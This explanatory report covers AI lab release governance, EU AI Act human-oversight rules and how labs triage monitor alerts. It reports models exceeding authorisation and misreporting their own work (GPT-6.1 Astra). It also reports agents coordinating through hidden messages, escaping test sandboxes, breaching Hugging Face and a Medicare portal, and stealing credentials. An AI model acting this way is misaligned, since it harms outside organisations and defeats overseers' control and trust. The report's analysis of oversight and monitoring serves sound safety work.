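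Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the new policy broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. He called it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can rewrite it at any time and readers must trust the company to use that freedom well. He also cited Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic does not follow the rules it recommends for the whole industry, at least while it is ahead, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

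The argument continued into October, when Nathan Calvin, another critic, included the change in a list of reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of the company's costly choices, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepted that these choices had been expensive.

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said the training delay was a precaution rather than a response to a particular danger. In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic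 would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The November pause is good evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue for safety. The critics' main complaint still stands, because a company that chose to pause can also choose to resume. The old pledge would have mattered most when Anthropic's leaders wanted to continue and had persuaded themselves that doing so was safe enough.

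### OpenAI's advisers and deciders

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. Similarly, an official in a US federal agency can accept a risk despite an independent reviewer's comments. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees the leadership's decisions. OpenAI (2025) stated that the committee could delay a major release until the company had resolved any safety concerns.

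The framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Neither level is a ban, so a company following these rules could build a model that can break into well-protected computer systems and still sell it, if its leaders were satisfied with the safeguards.

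In May 2026 OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. But by 18 August the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It therefore made both decisions below while it was revising its main rules.

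### GPT-6 Astra, released with restrictions

OpenAI first warned about Astra on 7 August. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explained that internal tests over the previous few days had shown large advances in coding and cybersecurity. Based on these results and expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. Two days later, the company announced the release in its *Safety overview* (2026) and called Astra its most capable broadly deployed model.

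OpenAI restricted access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools and added safeguards against misuse by customers and unauthorised actions by the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding product, may be able to review a flagged action. When a customer's own software runs Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, a flagged action stops the task.

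Interruptions like these are hard to avoid when attacks are rare. Suppose customers give Astra a million tasks a day and 100 of them are attacks. A safeguard that stops 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly stops 0.5 per cent of other tasks would miss five attacks and block about 5,000 legitimate tasks. A stricter safeguard would catch more attacks but also interrupt more customers. When OpenAI's leaders call the risk "sufficiently minimized", they are in effect accepting some number of missed attacks, but the company's promise to minimise the risk does not include that number.

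Outsiders could verify only part of this. Customers could see the safeguards interrupt their work, but they could not use the restricted tools to test how dangerous the model was without those safeguards. The best public evidence from outside the company came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In its simulations, Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Such an attack involves tampering with software that the real targets will later install.

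The institute's result supports OpenAI's claim that the model was dangerous. It does not show whether the safeguards were good enough for release, because a simulation may not reproduce how the public version behaves with all its safeguards in place.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld

On 28 September, the day before its developer conference, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The model was meant to do longer and more complicated tasks in ChatGPT and Codex with less help from people. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the *Wall Street Journal*.

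OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra found that the model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without asking, and used outside tools when that was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and had not done, and showed more of this deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

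The new model was also better at persisting when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and safety. A model trained to keep going may try to get around a missing password like any other obstacle, whereas a careful employee would stop and ask for it.

Neither Rai nor Mint reports how often the model misbehaved, how many tests OpenAI ran or what threshold it had set. Suppose testers gave each model 1,000 tasks, and the old one misreported its work on 20 of them and the new one on 35. Two models that misreport at the same underlying rate would differ by at least that much in about one comparison in 25. If the counts were 200 and 350 out of 10,000 tasks, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. In either case, OpenAI could truthfully have said that its tests found more deception. Outsiders could not run the tests themselves because they did not have the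 model.

It is also unclear how final the decision was, since press reports differed on whether OpenAI had paused, shelved or scrapped the release. Moon's (2026) headline, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, suggests the model will never come out, while Mint expected further news about it. Neither Rai nor Mint explains what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether the board's committee stepped in. Jain's account is therefore good evidence of the company's reasons, but not of how well its formal process worked.

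The decision suggests that safety staff have real influence at OpenAI, since withholding a flagship product just before a conference is embarrassing and probably expensive. But the company also had commercial reasons to wait. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its own work, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny after other models broke out of their test environments. GPT-6 Astra is a harder test of the safety staff's influence, because many customers would want its dangerous skills for legitimate security work. OpenAI released that model, although the UK institute had found it more prone than older models to take unauthorised action. Without the figures for both models, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 was much worse or OpenAI had become stricter.

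### Employers, shares and dismissal

The officers who approve or advise on these releases are employees, like a bank's model validators. They are often more senior, which gives them influence but also ties them more closely to the company's success. According to Anthropic, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, succeeding Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. Someone in that position can resist pressure from a sales department more easily than a junior reviewer can, but may also be judging the work of close colleagues.

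Founders usually own large stakes in their companies. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Scripps News reports that the company was worth $2 trillion that day and later settled at around $1.3 trillion. At the lower value, an officer who owned 1 per cent would lose $650 million on paper if news of a delay cut the share price by 5 per cent. Shares can also encourage caution, because a disaster could cost the officer far more. But the disaster might never happen, and a delay usually costs money immediately.

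Anthropic recognises this conflict when it chooses outside reviewers. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them there must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also must not be related to or live with anyone at the company. The policy has no such rules for the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive, who make the decision under review.

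OpenAI also pays its safety staff partly in shares. It advertised the job of Head of Preparedness, who leads its work on severe risks, at $550,000 a year plus equity, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced in February 2026 that the job would go to Dylan Scandinaro, who had been working at Anthropic. OpenAI had earlier moved Aleksander Madry, the first leader of its preparedness team, to a job on AI reasoning. The company can evidently reassign the person in charge of this work, though the move does not show that Madry had displeased anyone.

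Anthropic's policy does not state who appoints the Responsible Scaling Officer, who can dismiss them, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree about a release. Presumably the chief executive could replace an officer who kept refusing to approve releases. National public auditors are supposed to have fixed terms and protection from dismissal to prevent this. Safety officers at AI laboratories also have no equivalent of the professional regulator that an NHS clinical safety officer can cite when refusing to sign.

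An officer who lost an argument over a release could resign and tell the public why. Non-disparagement agreements forbid people to criticise a company, and Anthropic promises not to use them to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. A former officer would probably still have to keep technical secrets, and might own shares that would fall in value if people believed the warning.

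## People assigned to oversee AI systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, creates an oversight role that companies cannot abolish, unlike the rules that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for their own release decisions and can rewrite. Organisations that use a "high-risk" AI system will have to assign people to oversee it while it runs, and the company that built it will have to give those people the means to do so. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

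High-risk systems include tools for recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing and migration, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts can also be high-risk. A tool will probably still be high-risk in Europe if an employee makes the real decision, whereas a US federal agency can argue that such a tool is not high-impact. The European Commission wrote in draft guidelines that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

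The Act calls the developer the "provider". A deployer can become a provider, for example by putting its own name on another company's high-risk system or by creating an agent to sift CVs.

### What overseers can do

The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page in its online edition of the Act, lists what the overseer must be able to do:

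- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it safely to a halt

The provider has to enable these things only "as appropriate and proportionate". It can build the oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

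The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using an AI system at work. Banks that follow the EU's financial rules on internal governance automatically meet the monitoring duty.

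Neither article defines competence. A separate provision directs deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI but sets no required level. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams point to an organisational chart and assume it proves human oversight.

A deployer must suspend use of the system if the deployer has reason to think that using it as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 26 places this duty on the organisation and does not specify who inside it decides. An overseer may be able to stop the system, but a manager could presumably switch it back on. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 protects overseers from dismissal or requires them to be independent of the managers who wanted the tool.

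### A report about a hiring tool

Suppose a logistics company buys a tool that came on the market in January 2028 and uses it to sift 2,000 job applications, half of them from women. The tool rejects 50 per cent of the men and 60 per cent of the women. An overseer who reads 40 of the rejected applications should expect about 22 to be from women, compared with 20 if the tool rejected both sexes at the same rate, and she could not notice a difference that small.

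She could notice the gap in the logs. Across all 2,000 applications, it is 10 percentage points, about 4.5 times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. She looks further and finds that the tool marks applicants down for career breaks, which more of the women have taken.

On 3 March she reports this to the head of personnel, who agrees that the tool is probably discriminating. A breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights counts as a serious incident. The company must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that enforces the Act). The company should also suspend the tool.

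The provider must now make its own report to the authority. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires this as soon as the provider has established that the system caused the incident or that this is reasonably likely. The provider has at most 15 days, counted from when it learns of the incident or, "where applicable", from when the deployer does. If the 15 days start with the company's discovery, the deadline is 18 March. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that needs more time can send an incomplete report first.

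The provider must investigate and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could obscure the cause, such as by retraining it. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. It also informs the national bodies that protect fundamental rights and notifies the Commission.

If the company cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. If the provider built both the hiring tool and the language model it runs on, the Commission's AI Office would normally be in charge instead of the national authority.

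The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the purpose of these reports as early warning. Pooling information could help a good deal. If ten employers each used the tool on 200 applications, the same gap at any one of them would be only about 1.4 times its standard error, so a sensible overseer might dismiss it. The provider could see the pattern if the employers shared their monitoring data.

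But somebody has to notice a problem first, and the employer has mixed reasons to look for one. Evidence that its hiring tool discriminates could help rejected applicants sue. The employer would also need sensitive personal data to check for bias by ethnicity or disability. The July 2026 amendments allow deployers to use such data when strictly necessary to detect bias, but do not require them to check for bias.

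### Two people for each match

Remote biometric identification picks out people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify it. The official reason, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that a wrong match can have significant consequences for the person.

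The word "separately" is important. Suppose the system produces 100 false matches, and each checker wrongly confirms 20 of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, only about four will get past both. If the same lookalikes fool both checkers, or the second simply trusts the first, as many as 20 could get through.

EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for a second person in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Those are some of the uses where a false match could do the most harm. One overseer would still have to be able to override the system.

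Police who use remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, to search recorded material for a suspect must get authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. They must get it in advance or within 48 hours. A judge who can refuse a search is much more independent than a second officer in the same force. Police don't need authorisation for the first identification of a possible suspect from objective and verifiable facts. If authorisation is refused, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. They also cannot take a decision that harms someone's legal position solely because of the system's output.

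### The fundamental-rights assessment

Some deployers must also assess a high-risk system's effects on people's rights before they first use it. Article 27 of the Act applies this requirement to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Recital 96 gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

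The deployer describes how, when and how often it will use the system, whom the system may affect and how it could harm them. It also describes how humans will oversee the system and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must update this information when circumstances change. In similar cases, it can reuse an earlier assessment or rely on one carried out by the provider.

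The deployer sends the results of its Article 27 assessment to the market surveillance authority but doesn't need the authority's approval. Article 27 doesn't require comments from an independent reviewer, which US agencies must include in their impact assessments. Amsterdam completed a human rights assessment for Smart Check, its welfare-fraud model, but found the most serious problems only when it tried the model on new applicants.

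A city that used the same hiring tool would have to do an assessment, but the logistics company would not, because it is a private employer that doesn't provide a public service.

### Later dates and missing standards

The postponement came in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring and credit tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a summary by the law firm William Fry, still gave those dates on 3 December.

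The reasons given for the postponement in the Omnibus's recitals are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, according to Legal 500. Harmonised standards turn the Act's general requirements into specifications, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission had proposed to start the duties only after it confirmed that the standards and other tools were available. The European Parliament and the member states' governments chose fixed dates instead, so the duties can begin even if the standards are late again.

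Johann Laux, who studies human oversight at Oxford, said on the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast that ISO, the main international standards body, was writing a standard on human oversight but was "not near completion". The EU was still considering the delay at the time.

The Commission's guidelines were also incomplete in mid-2026. It had published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk and accepted comments until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The Act required guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, in September 2025. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists other documents planned for 2026, including guidelines on deployers' duties and a template for the fundamental-rights assessment.

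Many older systems will be exempt from these duties for longer. If a type and model of system is lawfully on the market before the relevant date, the provider can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements until the design changes significantly. If the logistics company's tool had come out in November 2027, the Act might not have required anyone to oversee it. Makers of hiring tools therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid major changes.

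### Whether overseers catch errors

The Act relies on the assumption that a trained person with enough authority will notice when an AI system goes wrong. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, tested part of this assumption in field experiments on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals, and also held interviews and workshops. The European Data Protection Supervisor reports that some professionals received recommendations from an AI system and others did not. The researchers used two systems, one of which was designed to reduce bias.

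The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests before fairness, whether or not the company had made those interests explicit.

This is a problem for Article 14, since discrimination is one of the main harms that overseers are supposed to prevent. If recruiters accept unfair recommendations as readily as fair ones, applicants depend on the provider having built a fair tool. The result is less relevant to errors that hurt the employer, because a recruiter has good reason to notice when the tool rejects an excellent engineer, much as loan officers complain when a model loses them sales.

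Researchers studying human oversight need to look at which recommendations people reverse as well as the final totals, because random reversals can also narrow a gap between groups. Suppose a biased tool recommends 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 equally qualified women, and a recruiter reverses one in five of its decisions at random, including rejections. The recruiter then chooses 56 men and 44 women, so the gap falls from 20 to 12 even though the recruiter did not notice the bias.

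Medical experiments have found similar weaknesses. In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, and their accuracy fell significantly when an AI system suggested the wrong rating. Article 14 requires providers to help overseers "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on AI output. Awareness may help, but if years of practice did not protect the radiologists, a warning in the instructions probably won't help much.

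Explanations of AI output can make human decisions worse. A 2021 study asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for patients described in short written cases, sometimes with a recommendation from a machine-learning system. They chose less accurately when the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation. Interpretation tools, which Article 14 mentions as an aid to the overseer, could therefore make a mistake more convincing. But the experts in both studies knew they were in an experiment, and might be more careful with real patients or less careful on a busy day.

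Some oversight jobs are close to impossible. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. Time is also a limit. For example, checking 2,000 job applications at ten minutes each would take 333 hours, and the company bought the tool to avoid that work, so the overseer can check only samples and overall patterns.

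Watching a system that usually works is dull. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators blamed her distraction but also found that Uber's system did too little to make sure she was paying attention.

### Oversight as an excuse

Critics of oversight rules worry that a person's presence can make a bad tool look acceptable. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns against treating human oversight as a "safety net" that justifies using a defective algorithm. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. Its makers relied on doctors to catch the mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time or tools to challenge the system, or did not understand it well enough to do so.

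Laux adds that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human oversees it. If the overseer is ineffective, that trust is misplaced. He also cites Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the machine takes the blame for a failure in its design. An employer could present its overseer to the public as a safeguard and later blame her for missing a fault.

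Article 14 of the Act describes human oversight as a way to reduce risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements for high-risk systems. A provider therefore can't lawfully sell a defective hiring tool just because recruiters will check its scores. Ali Shah, who advises companies on AI at the consulting firm Accenture, similarly said on the podcast with Laux that if a technology is not ready for a medical decision, it may be the wrong technology for now.

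The EDPS wants overseers to have better working conditions, with enough time, stable jobs and no reason to fear punishment for overruling the system. The Act deals directly with two of the EDPS's four conditions for effective oversight: the means to intervene and access to information. The references to "authority" and "support" in Article 26 partly cover another, the freedom to overrule the system, for which the EDPS cites Ben Green's work.

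Articles 14 and 26 don't mention the overseer's intentions, which is where the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiments fell short. An employer could comply with both articles and still reward recruiters only for filling vacancies quickly. The EDPS suggests ethical training, and giving workers and other affected people a say in how organisations design and use these systems, but neither measure would help much if recruiters' pay still depended on speed.

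Laux would go further and test the overseers themselves. He said an employer could give someone two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, then tick a box to confirm it had instructed them. To find out whether the instructions worked, the employer would have to test how the person used them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the same choice for regulators, who can use simple checklists or run more expensive experiments to test whether oversight works.

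Laux accepts that testing every policy would be slow and costly, and that checklists are cheaper and easier to use at scale. But a basic test can be simple. The logistics company could plant 30 faulty recommendations in the overseer's normal work over a few weeks. An overseer who catches 60 per cent of such faults would find about 18, and one who catches 90 per cent would find about 27. The company would then know roughly how much protection the overseer provides, although neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum share of errors an overseer must catch.

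## How alerts reach human reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models handle far more conversations and tasks than the companies' staff could read, so software picks out the ones a person should see. Some alerts are about a user who may be dangerous, and others are about an AI agent that has gone beyond its instructions. A model can also flag a possible problem itself.

Someone on triage then separates urgent alerts from the rest, a reviewer finds out what happened, and a more senior person decides what to do, which may include telling the police, a regulator or the victim. In 2025 and 2026, serious cases at OpenAI went wrong at several of these steps.

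### A thousand alerts a day

Suppose a laboratory's models handle a million sessions a day, and ten of those sessions involve a serious problem. A monitor catches 90 per cent of the serious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. It sends about 1,009 alerts, of which nine are real. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, reviewing them all takes about 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts.

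A reviewer on one of those shifts reads 48 alerts and sees a real one about once every two or three days. A reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99 per cent of the time. Months of false alarms can lead people to trust a machine too little, which is the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to trust it too much.

The laboratory could raise the monitor's threshold for sending an alert. If the monitor then caught seven of the ten serious sessions each day and wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of all other sessions, it would send 107 alerts a day, just over two shifts of work. It would also miss three serious sessions a day instead of one, or about 730 more a year.

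A second model could instead sort the alerts before anyone reads them. If it discarded 90 per cent of the false alarms and, by mistake, one of the nine real alerts, reviewers would get about 108 alerts, eight of them real. They would do nearly the same work as with the stricter monitor and see one additional serious case. But nobody would see the discarded alerts unless someone regularly checked a sample of them.

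Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, uses a language model to sort its security signals. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this system first revealed the attack on the company in July.

Reviewing alerts quickly also requires extra staff. The 1,009 alerts come to about 42 an hour, enough to keep seven reviewers busy day and night. Because alerts arrive in bursts, a laboratory with only seven people on duty would soon have a queue.

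Each later step also loses some cases. Suppose reviewers recognise 80 per cent of the real alerts, and their superiors act on three-quarters of the cases they receive. Of the ten serious sessions, the monitor catches nine, about seven reach a decision-maker, and five or six lead to action. If most cases are lost at the later steps, a better monitor would help less than its designers might expect.

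### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who had spent several days describing scenes of gun violence. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says about a dozen employees examined the messages. Some saw a possible real threat and thought the Canadian authorities should know. Others questioned whether the case met the standard for involving the police. The company's leaders decided not to report the user, and OpenAI banned the account.

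On 10 February 2026 the user, an 18-year-old, killed eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, most of them at a school, and then apparently killed herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

OpenAI's standard for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that the company had found no credible or imminent planning. The company was arguably right about "imminent", since the attack came about eight months later. But the standard can miss someone who becomes dangerous slowly, because that person may never write anything that looks imminent. After a ban, the company can also no longer monitor the person through that account.

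OpenAI's reviewers probably did not know that local police had visited the home several times because of mental-health concerns, or that firearms had at one point been temporarily taken away. A local officer who could combine this history with the messages might have taken them more seriously than OpenAI did. But a report might also have changed nothing, because the police already had reasons to worry about her.

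The objection to wider reporting is that it would harm people who write something violent to a chatbot but would never act on it. OpenAI says it avoids over-enforcement because unannounced police visits to someone's home can be distressing, and because of privacy, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). If 1,000 users a year wrote equally alarming messages and two of them were going to attack someone, a company that reported all 1,000 would send the police to 998 people who were never going to hurt anyone, some of them in a mental-health crisis. Other users might stop confiding in a chatbot, and they may have nobody else to tell.

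This is a strong argument against reporting every violent conversation, but it is weaker in a case that a dozen people had already read and some wanted to report. By then the decision was about one person, and the people who had read the messages did not have the final say.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 for failing to warn the police. The lawsuit also alleges that, despite Sam Altman's public apologies, OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

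On 30 October, OpenAI announced new limits on ChatGPT, to start within weeks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), a blog post based on the company's announcement, lists several:

- ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out, whatever the user's age or reason for asking.
- It will be more careful with information that someone could misuse when the user's recent chats show warning signs of violence.
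- OpenAI is working to apply those stricter limits to anyone it predicts is under 18, even without warning signs.
- It also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which a user fixates on violence.

These limits affect what ChatGPT does but don't settle when OpenAI's staff should call the police. OpenAI said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or about two a day, but gave no breakdown. Without the number of cases that staff reviewed and decided not to refer, it is hard to tell whether OpenAI would now side with the reviewers who wanted to report the Tumbler Ridge account.

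### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during cybersecurity tests that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. Its technical report on the attack shows that staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks.

In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and sometimes using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit security flaws. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

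The agents had begun to attack OpenAI's own systems as well as their assigned targets. The decision may still have seemed reasonable, because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to behave like a hacker, and an alert about hacking looks like a sign that the test is working.

A second alert followed on 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out a service on the research network. This time, responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. But the leaders in charge of detection and response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating with one another or why it mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

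Hugging Face itself detected the attack, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

OpenAI made the connection only after another internal alert on 19 July. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, a Tom's Hardware article citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that roughly ten days passed between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation to Hugging Face.

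Different people at OpenAI had seen different parts of the problem, and for most of July nobody had connected those parts. The May team knew about the messages, and the responders on 27 June knew that the agents were using the messages to move around the network. On 7 July, the leaders who could have kept the tests switched off apparently understood neither point.

### Half an hour to decide

OpenAI has since changed what happens after an alert. It is expanding an automated system that checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding any. The most serious alerts page someone who can end the experiment, at any hour. OpenAI expects teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is also working on a way to stop a test automatically when nobody answers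 the page.

The important change is to what staff do when they are unsure. On 27 June, responders knew that the alert was genuine but let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false to let the test continue, which they could not have done.

On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Pausing the right tests within half an hour of the alert would have prevented this.

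The rule will also stop some harmless work. If one in 100 alerts in the earlier example were serious enough to page someone, staff would make about ten of these decisions a day. Researchers who kept losing experiments to false alarms would probably ask for a looser rule.

OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI ran the test itself on an incident it had already studied, so the result does not show how the system would handle a new kind of misbehaviour. People outside the company may soon see some of the evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's new outside assessors, will see flagged behaviour and records of interventions.

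OpenAI was also still working out who can pause a test, isolate a system, notify a victim and approve a restart. Its planned protocol will set this out. Restarting a test deserves as much care as pausing one. On 5 July, responders took the damaged service offline, but the tests were running again within two days.

### The Medicare portal

Three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent's task was to research spending on medicine, and it retrieved non-public files after the site blocked it. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

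This happened on 18 June in the United States, or 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs much of what followed from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* adds information about the report made to Australia's cyber security centre.

| What happened | Date in Australia | Time since the previous step |
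|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | Nearly eight weeks |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 10 September | At least four weeks |
| The agency's staff see the email | 11 September | About 36 hours |
| The agency tells the Australian Cyber Security Centre | 15 September | Four days |
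| The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 19 September | Four days |

The longest delay came before anyone at OpenAI knew about the breach. The company found it in a review of billions of old test and training runs, which it began after the Hugging Face attack. Until then, it had mostly monitored models' reasoning during coding work inside the company, and an agent looking up medical spending would not have been an obvious one to watch.

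The next four weeks are harder to excuse, because OpenAI's security team knew while the victim was still unaware. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised at an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said OpenAI had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). This suggests the company had waited to know more before informing the victim.

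Then OpenAI sent its warning to an address where the public can report security problems. Staff checked that inbox once a day, and it was prone to hoaxes. Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, admitted that the government could manage the inbox better. But OpenAI knew how unusual its message was, and could have called the agency's head of cybersecurity instead.

On 16 September, six days after that email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. OpenAI puts cases that affect other organisations on what it calls its "Slow Track", and intends to publish a first notice of them as soon as possible. Delaying public notice has a good security reason, since describing an open flaw could help someone else use it. That reason doesn't justify a delay in telling the organisation with the flaw, because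 it needs to know about the flaw to fix it.

Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately and give them regular updates. The company is also reviewing tests since November 2025 for other breaches, and would support laws that make reporting them compulsory.

### Breaches in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic had similar incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

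If the first of these breaches was in April, the public heard of it about three months later. The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, which suggests that one company's disclosure led others to check their own records. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Meta also reported in the following weeks that its models had hacked real systems during tests.

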